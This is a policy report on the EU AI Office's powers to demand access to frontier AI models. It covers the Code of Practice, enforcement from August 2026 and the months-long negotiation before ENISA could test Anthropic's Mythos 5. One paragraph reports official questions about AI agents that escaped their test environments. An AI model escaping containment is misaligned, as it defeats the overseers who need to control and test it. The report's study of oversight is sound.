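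A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in detail how to meet these duties. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), developers that sign it are presumed to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

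Signatories send the AI Office two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework describes the company's general method for assessing and limiting risk. The company must finalize it at least two weeks before placing the model on the EU market, and send it within five business days of finalizing it. The Model Report covers the individual model and explains why the company considers its risks acceptable. It is due by the time the model goes on the market, although a company acting in good faith may send an interim report by then and the full one up to 15 business days later.

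Under the Code, the deadline of two weeks before the EU launch applies to the framework, and signatories only have to finish the full risk assessment before launch. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* instead says the two-week deadline applies to the assessment. Either way, the AI Office receives documents about the model rather than the model itself.

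The Model Report can still reveal something about future models. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that the report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models, and the techniques it plans to use to develop the model further over the next six months.

### What the Commission can demand

Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the EU AI Act set out the Commission's main powers. Under Article 91, it can request documents and any other information it needs to check that a provider is complying.

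Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can evaluate a model to check compliance if the information it obtained under Article 91 was insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel, without first requesting information.

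Article 92 mentions access through an interface and to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets the Commission demand the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the testers are doing. British officials asked for weights in 2023 and gave up, and they had to negotiate over logging, whereas the Commission can require both in a decision with a deadline. These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

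The Commission may have difficulty finding outside experts, because many of the people best able to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with the developer, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. The rules do not automatically exclude people with such ties, but a developer can object to an appointment.

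If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can use Article 93 to request measures that reduce the risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The provider may offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding.

The Commission can fine a company that ignores such a request, refuses access or fails to supply information. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If that company's turnover tripled to €60 billion in the year it refused access, and the Commission fined it before the year ended, the maximum would still be €600 million, or 1% of its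 current turnover.

Imposing a fine also takes time. The Commission must first send the company preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to answer them. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel the fine or change its amount.

### Three models and one calendar

Suppose a developer begins training a model on 1 March 2027, already knows that the model will pass the threshold, and plans to launch it worldwide on 1 October. The table compares this case with two others: one in which the developer keeps testing the model internally, and one in which it sells the model everywhere except the EU.

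| | Sold in the EU from 1 October | Still in internal testing on 1 October | Sold elsewhere from 1 October, but not in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification to the Commission | By 15 March | By 15 March, if the company plans to sell it in the EU | Probably not required |
| Model Report under the Code | 1 October, or 22 October after an interim report | Not yet due | Not due |
| Earliest clear power to demand access | 1 October | None | None |
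| Fine for refusing access | Up to 3% of turnover | Doubtful | Doubtful |

If the developer sells the model in the EU, then on launch day the Commission could start the process for demanding access. It would then have to consult the Board, adopt a decision and give the developer time to comply. If that took six weeks, its testers would begin using the model on 12 November, six weeks after customers did. An informal arrangement could be quicker, but the developer would have to agree to it.

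The Act may be easier to apply to unreleased updates than to unreleased new models. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats later development on the same large training run as part of the same model's life. If the underlying model is already on sale in the EU, the Commission can therefore argue that the Act already covers a new version before the company launches it. This argument would not apply to a model from an entirely new training run.

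The internal model could remain out of the Commission's reach for a long time. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. He identifies several arguments for applying the Act to models that a company uses only in-house, but calls the question open. One argument is that Article 2(1) covers anyone who puts an AI system into service in the EU, and Article 3(11) defines that to include supplying a system for one's own use there. A developer that gives staff in its Dublin office an internal coding assistant could therefore be covered.

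However, this rule concerns AI systems, meaning products built on models, while Articles 91 to 93 concern the models themselves. The preamble also excludes a developer's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This leaves some room for argument, because if an unreleased model writes most of the code for a product sold in Europe, its use might well be essential to that product. Lawmakers could have settled the matter by mentioning internal use, as California did in its 2025 law on frontier models, which requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from such use.

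The third model, which the company sells everywhere except the EU, can still affect Europeans. The Act covers some foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU, and CMS considers it unclear whether that would include a model blocked in the EU but used to hack software there. The argument that it would seems weak, because the victim of an attack is not really using the model's output, and the provision refers to systems rather than models.

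The Commission has a better chance if the developer sells a guarded version of the same model in the EU, because it could demand employee-level access to that version. Employees can usually switch off the filters, so testers would see much of what the unguarded version can do. If the developer keeps every version out of the EU, the Commission has to ask for access without a clear legal power to demand it, as it did during the five months that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited to test a Mythos model.

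### Can the Commission test a model before release?

The Act does not support the impression, given by some press coverage, that the Commission can evaluate a new model before anyone in the EU can use it. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, summarised the new powers as letting the Commission "evaluate models before release". Article 92 does not mention a date, but it applies only to models within the scope of the Act, and Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model is placed on the market. In the guidance on its enforcement powers, the Commission mentions requesting access to a model but does not claim a right to do so before launch.

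The claim can still be right if "release" means general release. A company that gives a model to a few European customers in September and to the public in October has probably placed it on the market in September. The Commission could then demand access before the public release. Staged releases like this became common for the most capable models in 2026, so this power could be useful if the early customers include Europeans.

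The duties also begin before launch. Pistillo separates the question of internal models from a company's duties before it releases a model the Act will cover. Under the Code, signatories assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. After launch, the Commission can ask what the company did earlier and penalise it for an inadequate assessment. The company therefore has a reason to test carefully before launch, but officials do not get early access.

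The July 2026 implementing rules give the Commission one power that could stop a launch. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it finds at first sight that the provider has broken the Act. It could do this without having tested the model, for example over a failure to notify. A developer could challenge such an order in court by arguing that the Act lets the Commission make rules about evaluations and procedures for fines, but not give itself a new power to block models.

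### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year, according to EUbusiness. Instead, the AI Office held technical discussions with developers. The Commission still calls these discussions its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where they fall short.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while an article on Mondaq, which carries law firms' briefings, gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely. Mätzler's firm represents developers before the AI Office, so he was close to the requests, and 29 August was a Saturday. Both dates could be right if the AI Office sent the requests in batches.

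Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which in some areas of EU law means that the recipient need not reply. According to Mondaq, this is true of simple requests about AI systems that the AI Office supervises. But Article 91 requires providers of general-purpose models to "supply the information requested", without distinguishing simple requests from formal decisions. A developer therefore has to answer a request under Article 91 whatever the request is titled, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply.

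Some of the requests concerned safety, as Borak (2026) had expected in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*. According to Mondaq, these covered security, independent external evaluations and how companies monitor models already on sale. The Commission sent others to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal discussions. It has not published a full list of the recipients.

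On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from their test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon about the questions. The companies had answered the August requests and reported incidents, but officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The officials wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

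It is disputed whether the Act covers these incidents at all. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* cites a Euronews report that experts think the Act does not apply to tests before launch. A Commission official told Euronews that it could apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The exemption for pre-launch tests does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term for deliberate trials outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape does not easily fit that description. The Commission has a stronger case if the company was testing a model it already sold in the EU.

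The AI Office's limited staff may slow it down more than gaps in its powers. In a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Office also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, who will support model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But the panel's role is advisory, and running a month of tests on a model's weights requires a permanent team.

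Bach and Newman describe regulatory capacity in terms of legal authority, coherence and expertise. The AI Office has the legal authority that CAISI and AISI lack. It is also reasonably coherent, since one body supervises all providers of general-purpose models. It is weakest in expertise. If developers think its staff cannot make much use of a model, they may expect the office to rely on documents and not use its power to demand access.

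### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could see models earlier than the Act's formal powers allow. They are independent experts who work with a developer for an extended period and have access similar to an employee's to its internal models, systems, staff and documents. On 27 November the AI Office invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on the idea. The European Commission's *Call for participants* lists questions such as how long evaluators should stay, whether they should hear about new training methods in advance and when a company may delay or censor what evaluators publish.

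Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier companies, according to Martino Lena. A team of officials could tell the Commission directly about an unreleased model, but independent evaluators' contracts might restrict what they can pass on. The confidentiality terms therefore matter as much to the Commission as the access itself.

For models not yet on the market, either arrangement would probably need the developer's consent, over which the Commission has some influence through the Code. Signatories already have to use external evaluators in many cases, and Virkkunen describes external testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act. If the Commission decided that embedded evaluation was the proper way to assess certain risks, developers that wanted to keep their presumption of compliance would have a reason to accept it before launch.

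Martino Lena doubts that access alone would give the AI Office enough to judge a company's decisions. When GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous request during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success. This avoids underestimating the model, but OpenAI chose to assume that the model could have done the task and did not measure whether it could. Lena proposes that the Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make such choices, so that it can compare companies and question their reasons. Embedded evaluators could spot these choices more easily if they knew where to look.

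### How strong is the threat to the market?

The best-known case of a developer changing a product to stay in a European market predates the AI Act. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data through ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy, then restored it on 28 April after adding clearer privacy information, an age check, and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training.

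The case is good evidence that a European regulator can get an American developer to act within weeks, even when it controls only one national market. Other European authorities were also looking at ChatGPT, so OpenAI had reason to fear similar orders elsewhere. But the changes OpenAI made were easy to make, and none of them affected the model or its launch in other countries. A demand for employee-level access to a new model would be a greater burden on a developer.

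Other companies have kept products out of the EU. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. When it released Llama 3.2, it did not license those models to people or companies based there, although Europeans could still use products that others had built with them. Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU that year, citing EU competition rules for large digital platforms, and brought them to European iPhones in April 2025.

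Meta had relatively little to lose, because it gave the Llama models away. A company that sells subscriptions and business services in Europe loses revenue for as long as it stays out. These cases show that companies can launch a product elsewhere and make Europeans wait. But neither company was avoiding a government test, so the cases do not show how a developer would respond to a request under Article 92.

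That option limits what the EU could gain by making a test a condition of sale. If the invented loss of 600 used earlier represents a year's European sales, a two-month test before the European launch would cost the developer 100. Postponing the worldwide launch by two months would cost much more, so the developer would probably launch elsewhere on schedule and delay only the European launch.

The Commission also has to consider that if it withdraws a popular model, European hospitals and businesses lose the services they built on it. A fine falls mostly on the developer, so it is probably the more believable threat for an ordinary refusal. The Commission could still justify a withdrawal if it found a serious danger, but it would need enough evidence to defend the decision in court.

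### American pressure on European rules

A developer that refuses the Commission may hope for help from Washington. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice. That August, President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies. In December the US Trade Representative threatened to restrict European service companies or charge them fees, and named Mistral, Europe's best-known AI developer, as one of them.

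The Commission continues to enforce EU law against large technology companies. It fined Google €2.95 billion under competition law in September 2025, and the social network X €120 million under its rules for online platforms that December. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, but the delay did not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare noted while lawmakers were still negotiating it. The Commission gained those powers in August as planned and used them within weeks.

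Pressure could still make the Commission act more slowly or impose smaller fines. In the invented figures, if American threats cut the large market's chance of punishing a refusal from 10% to 3%, the total is 24, still above the cost of 20, so the regulator gets access. At 2%, the total falls to 18 and the developer refuses. This matters only for models the developer already sells in the EU, since it has little to fear from refusing before a model is on sale there.

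## The EU's five-month wait to test a Mythos model

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, almost four months before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The company did not offer the model for sale in the EU, so the Commission had to ask for access. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing a Mythos model. ENISA was testing a later version, Mythos 5, and Anthropic had already launched its successor.

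### Talks in April

Anthropic chose 12 American technology companies as the core of Project Glasswing and gave the Preview to about 40 other organisations, which it did not name. AISI published its test results within a week of the announcement. In the EU, Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies about their contact with Anthropic. Only Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) confirmed that it had opened talks, according to The Decoder.

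BSI's head, Claudia Plattner, said the talks had given her agency meaningful insight into how the model worked, but no chance to test it. An agency can use such talks to help warn companies about what kind of attacks to expect, but it still has to rely on the developer's claims about how well the model performs. None of the September reports on ENISA's access mentions a German test.

ENISA declined to say whether it was in contact with Anthropic. The Commission's AI Office had been holding technical meetings with the company about the Code of Practice since August 2025, according to ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic's Mythos*. On 6 May the office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a European Parliament committee that discussions with Anthropic had not produced access to Mythos. She also said her office's analysis showed that the model had significant capabilities, according to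 LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Without access, the office presumably based that analysis on what Anthropic and outside testers had published or told it.

### Two offers in May

The following week, OpenAI offered the Commission its own model for finding and exploiting security flaws. The offer came in a letter from George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's work with governments. He said the company had also begun contacting member states and wanted to help defend Europe's institutions, utilities and infrastructure.

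In *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, Schaefer (2026) identifies the model as ChatGPT 5.5-Cyber. He says OpenAI was already sharing it with the AI Office, businesses and governments, and that OpenAI's engineers would also give security briefings. LaCasse describes the two sides as still in talks, so it is unclear when European officials could first use it.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to be generous, since a ministry or utility that tries a model may later buy it. The offer also made Anthropic look uncooperative. Anthropic had declined to attend the hearing on 6 May, citing short notice. On 11 May the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that four or five meetings with the company had not led to access. The same month, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen calling for ENISA to get the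 model, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

At the end of May, Commission officials went to San Francisco to meet Anthropic. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) gave 28 May as the expected date, while Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* dates the meeting to 29 May. That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

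The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep its access secure. In *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, Pisonero Hernández quotes a source close to the talks who called this the priority. Anyone who stole ENISA's login would get a powerful hacking tool, so Anthropic had good reason to settle security first.

### From June to August

Less than two weeks after the offer, the US government barred foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It withdrew those controls on 30 June. The next day, the Commission said the offer "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

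Six days later, Bertuzzi wrote in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) that ENISA and other European authorities had gained restricted access through Glasswing. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement. He was probably describing the invitation, because in September he reported ENISA's access as news in Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

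The American directive cannot account for the whole delay. About 102 days passed between Anthropic's offer and the confirmation that ENISA was testing. The controls were in force for 18 of those days, and another 72 came after Washington had withdrawn the controls. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the two sides spent months arguing over the type and scope of ENISA's access, and that foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained unresolved even after Washington eased its restrictions. No account gives the share of the delay caused by the dispute or by the restrictions.

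The directive reportedly named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so Anthropic might still have been able to give ENISA the older Preview. Anthropic may have been reluctant to risk irritating Washington, or the two sides may have lost interest in a model that already had a successor.

On 7 July, during the talks, the European Commission presented its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) for dealing with AI that can find and exploit security flaws. In it, the Commission complains that "often non-European decisions" determine who gets access to such models. It promises a blueprint by the end of 2026, with criteria for which European organisations should get access and steps to take if a developer or foreign government cuts them off.

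The blueprint will guide developers without adding to their legal duties. Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission would not propose new legislation with the plan and would focus on enforcing existing rules, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*.

ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are also due to build a secure platform for testing AI on cybersecurity tasks by the end of 2026. Participants will have to arrange their own access to the models, so the platform will not help an organisation that a developer has turned down. It also will not check whether models comply with the AI Act. For that kind of work, the Commission plans a separate European evaluation team in 2027 to assess models' risks and support the AI Office.

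### What ENISA got

On 10 September Regnier said that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and would not get Mythos 5.1. He added that the agency had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

| Model | First release (2026) | ENISA's position on 10 September | Time since release |
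|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April, to selected organisations | No reported test | About five months |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June, to selected partners | Testing | About three months |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to selected American organisations | No access | Nine days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Testing | About a week |

The five-month wait therefore ran from the announcement of one model to the testing of another. The times in the table are upper limits, because ENISA may have started testing some days before the Commission confirmed it.

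All the reported access came after release, so ENISA had no chance to find problems in these models beforehand. Testing Mythos 5 in September was still useful because Anthropic had never released it to the public, so ENISA could learn about its abilities before most attackers had anything similar.

It is unclear how much ENISA could learn. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA was testing, so the safeguards may have been stronger or weaker than in the version AISI tested. The accounts do not describe ENISA's version of Astra either. If ENISA received only what an ordinary customer could buy, getting it within a week was a much smaller achievement than early access to a version with reduced safeguards would have been.

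ENISA is allowed to use Mythos 5 only for defensive purposes, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. That should let it look for flaws in European software, but it is less clear whether it can also run simulated attacks like AISI's. If it can't, it will learn more about how useful the model is to defenders than about how dangerous the model is.

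ENISA did the testing, but the AI Act gives the power to demand access to the AI Office. No published account reports that the AI Office issued a formal demand, and Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. It is also unknown whether ENISA may pass its detailed findings to the AI Office. The Next Web nevertheless called ENISA's access one of the first clear examples of the system the Act was designed to create.

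### Why the Commission had little to threaten

Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico in April that the EU was left out because Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview on its market. The Act's strongest penalty, removal from sale, was therefore no threat. Regnier said the Commission was examining other laws, including the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products. But like the AI Act, that law covers products sold in the EU, so it did not help much.

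Anthropic sold other models in Europe, and the Commission could in theory have threatened action against them, but only for a reason connected with those models, because EU courts can annul a decision that an institution makes for a purpose other than the one the law gives.

The Commission's position improved because Anthropic made Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, available worldwide again on 1 July. From 2 August the Commission could demand employee-level access to Fable 5, and that access might have revealed much of what Mythos 5 could do.

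Under the invented figures from earlier, giving ENISA access costs the developer 10 instead of 20, because testing after release does not delay a launch. A third team's test, after the American and British ones, is worth 1.5 to the developer. In April the Commission could not add any pressure, so the benefit of granting access was 8.5 less than the cost. Once the developer had European sales of 600 to protect, a 1.5% chance of losing them would have added 9, just enough to make granting access worthwhile.

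A regulator's power to punish developers can also make them less willing to let it test their models. Bertuzzi writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have favoured AISI for evaluations because it has no regulatory power. The AI Office could base an order or a fine on what it found in a test. ENISA has no such power over AI models, so working with it could be a safer way for Anthropic to satisfy Brussels. If so, the AI Office's powers may have encouraged Anthropic to cooperate without anyone having to invoke them, which would look to outsiders much like an ordinary voluntary agreement.

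### What produced the access

Regnier made the legal threat openly in May, saying that once the enforcement powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos. Those powers may well have helped, since access was confirmed 39 days after they took effect, following months of slow negotiation. Anthropic could also see the August deadline coming when it made its offer in late May. But the Commission has not said whether pressure led to the agreement.

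ENISA received Mythos 5 but not Mythos 5.1, which is a reason to doubt that the law was enough to secure access. If Anthropic was selling Fable 5.1, the general version, in Europe, the Commission had about the same legal power over the new pair of models as over the old pair. Yet according to AISI, no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. The comparison is imperfect because the Commission had had only nine days to press for the new version.

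American consent explains this difference better. In May, Schaefer reported that Washington opposed wider access to Mythos because of security concerns. ICT Business reported that the EU was pressing both the US administration and Anthropic for talks. After Washington lifted the June controls, Anthropic said it was still working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners. ENISA's access to Mythos 5 was confirmed shortly after selected American organisations had received its successor. No official has said publicly that Washington approved ENISA's access, so this explanation is an inference.

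Even if Washington had the final say, Anthropic still needed a reason to want ENISA as a tester, and OpenAI's offer probably provided one. It came about three weeks before Anthropic's and gave European officials a company to compare Anthropic with. It also gave Anthropic a commercial reason to respond, because European public bodies that got used to OpenAI's model might end up buying it. But this better explains when Anthropic made its offer than when access began, almost four months after OpenAI's letter.

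Pressure from Parliament probably mattered less. Its members could embarrass Anthropic but not make it share a model. Their letter may have encouraged the Commission to push harder, though its officials were already seeking access.

ENISA's and the AI Office's expertise does not explain the timing either. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, told Schaefer that Anthropic may have wanted only the best outside testers, to limit leaks and bureaucracy. He called the AI Office an "unknown quantity" compared with AISI. The Decoder reported that the AI Office had more than 125 staff but serious hiring problems in 2025, with leadership posts unfilled and pay rules too rigid to attract people from industry. According to The Next Web, the office had a 36-person enforcement team when enforcement began in August 2026. These limits help explain why Britain got Mythos Preview first, but there is little sign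 that European expertise improved enough between April and September to change Anthropic's mind.

The most plausible explanation is that OpenAI's offer and the approaching enforcement date gave Anthropic reasons to cooperate with the EU, while the US government influenced when Anthropic could do so and with which model.

### Since September

ENISA does not appear to have published results from its Mythos 5 tests by early December. Its November assessment of European cybersecurity describes Mythos as a substantial advance, but Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports no findings from ENISA's own tests. The assessment rated the threat to the EU as "substantial" over the two years to July 2026, a period that ended before ENISA had access to Mythos 5. The agency was still working out how to include AI's effects in that rating.

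The same assessment helps show how much harm the wait may have done. In an ENISA survey, 45% of IT service management providers took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. These companies run systems for others, so their customers stay exposed too. For these providers, patching faster could reduce the danger by about as much as giving ENISA the model three months earlier. ENISA expects AI to find flaws faster than many organisations can check and fix them, so earlier access would be of limited use without more people to make the fixes.

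Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told Parliament in May that the lack of access was not "doomsday", because companies were already using less capable models to find and repair their own flaws. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, worried more about European banks, because their ageing software and close connections could let one failure spread, while leading American banks already had access to Mythos. Weaker models can help banks with many ordinary flaws, but they cannot show which others Mythos would find.

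On 1 December several EU ministers called for more international cooperation on AI safety. Around the same time, Anthropic announced that Claude models not yet released to the public had solved some of the equations behind two encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, a Greek report based on Politico's coverage. Unless Anthropic had already supplied those models in the EU, the Commission could again do little more than ask for access.

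## States with neither the developers nor a large regulated market

South Korea, Japan, Singapore, Canada, Australia and India all have a government institute or programme for AI safety. None is home to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and none has a law requiring companies to let officials test a frontier model before selling it. There is no public evidence that any of the six has tested one of those companies' models before its first release. Five of them later got some access to a Mythos model, but it went mainly to agencies and companies that defend computer systems, not to the institutes that test models.

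| Country | Dealings with developers | Access to a Mythos model | Who got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Agreements with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | June 2026, then interrupted | Internet security agency; reportedly three large companies |
| Japan | Agreement with Anthropic | June 2026 | Government and some banks |
| Canada | OpenAI gave the safety institute its protocols | June 2026 | Cyber security centre |
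| Australia | Agreement with Anthropic | June 2026 | Government and unnamed companies |
| India | Talks with Anthropic and Washington | Probably after mid-July 2026 | Computer emergency response team; possibly others |
| Singapore | Agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic | None reported | – |

### What each government received

Until June 2026 Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to the American and British governments and about 50 mostly American organisations. On 2 June, eight weeks after announcing the model, it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders* names India, Japan, South Korea, several European states and NATO among those reportedly included.

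Anthropic wanted these organisations to find and fix flaws in important software before other companies had equally capable models. It expected other companies to catch up in six to twelve months, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). A cyber agency that scans a power company's software with the model learns where the software is weak, and learns about the model only incidentally. AISI's job is to measure what the model could do for an attacker and whether its safeguards hold.

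South Korea has signed more agreements than most countries. Its science ministry reached one with Anthropic on 18 June, after earlier ones with OpenAI and Google DeepMind (김, *정부, 앤트로픽과 'AI 안전' 협력 체결…글로벌 AI 동맹 확대*, 2026). The ministry said the country was the fourth to form a security partnership with OpenAI (IANS, *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI*, 2026). Under the Anthropic agreement, the company and South Korea's AI Safety Institute will evaluate models and autonomous agents together. The work includes testing safety and misuse in a Korean-language context (Asia Today, *글로벌 AI 안전 동맹 추진”…앤트로픽과 ‘맞손’ 잡은 과기부*). The reported terms include no commitment to do any of this before release.

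The country's internet security agency, KISA, joined Glasswing on 3 June. The Straits Times' *South Korea secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says* relays a report that Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and SK Telecom joined too. Nine days later, the US directive against foreign use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 effectively halted the Korean members' access, according to 박 and 차 in *앤트로픽 “중단된 미토스 모델, 수일 내 재개될 것”…정부, ‘AI 안전 동맹’ 총력전*. The ministry therefore signed its agreement with Anthropic while the company could not supply its newest models to anyone in Korea.

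Japan learned from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent when it would get Anthropic's Mythos model. Bessent, who visited until 13 May, said the government and Japanese financial institutions would have access within two weeks, according to Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama in The Straits Times' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic’s latest AI*. It took about three weeks. Japan Today's *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security* reported on 3 June that the government and some banks had Mythos. Major Japanese banks had received OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber the week before, but the report does not mention the government getting that model.

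Canada's access came through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of its signals intelligence agency. By April, two months earlier, its AI Safety Institute had obtained all of OpenAI's "protocols" after a mass shooting, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). The shooter had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February. It then emerged that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT over worrying conversations but had not told the police. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, met OpenAI's chief executive and said that the company must protect children "or the hammer comes down". The government also said that Solomon would ask the institute to examine OpenAI's model, but that model was already on sale.

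Australia signed an agreement with Anthropic in April that covers joint safety evaluations and findings on new models' capabilities and risks. iTnews' *Anthropic signs deal with federal government* compares it to the company's agreements with the American, British and Japanese institutes. The agreement did not give Australia early access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic reportedly briefed Australian agencies after announcing the model, and they had to wait until June to use it.

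The Indian reports conflict. In early June, Business Standard's *Govt's cybersecurity efforts get Anthropic's Claude Mythos boost* cited an unnamed source as saying that several agencies already had access. But on 3 July the top official at the IT ministry, S. Krishnan, said that India was still "talking with American counterparts" about joining Glasswing, according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). Ten days later he confirmed that the talks were continuing. Anthropic may have invited the agencies in June but not connected them before the directive came, much as happened with ENISA.

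India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, eventually got access to the model. The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* reports that the agency is running only small experiments because it doesn't want to put sensitive government data on an outside company's servers. A government that gets access this way therefore takes on some risk that its own data will leak, which limits what it can learn.

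Singapore appears to have received the least access, although it has worked with Anthropic since 2023. On 5 May a minister told parliament that the government had no direct access to Mythos and that people should "not assume that we will always have early access to every frontier model", according to ORF Middle East, a think tank. The reports on the June expansion did not name Singapore. Ten days after that expansion, Singapore signed an agreement with Microsoft to explore ways to get frontier models for safety tests. The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* reports that the regulator pointed out that Microsoft's cloud offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That could make testing easier, but customers can already buy the models in a cloud catalogue.

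In October Singapore also signed an agreement with Anthropic, covering testing and evaluation. But Michael Sellitto, who runs Anthropic's policy work in the region, said it gives Singapore no priority access to frontier models before their commercial release, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*. Companies rarely say this explicitly. Other governments' agreements with Anthropic use similar language about joint evaluation, so it would be unwise to read a promise of early access into them.

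### Market size without an access law

India is among the largest markets for ChatGPT and Claude by number of users, but it has no law that would let it remove a model from sale if the developer refused a test. It began asking for "equitable" access to Anthropic's Mythos in April, according to Mint's *India in talks with US for 'equitable' access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, and was still asking six weeks after Canada had the model. Canada has about a thirty-fifth of India's population, which suggests that size alone does not give a government leverage.

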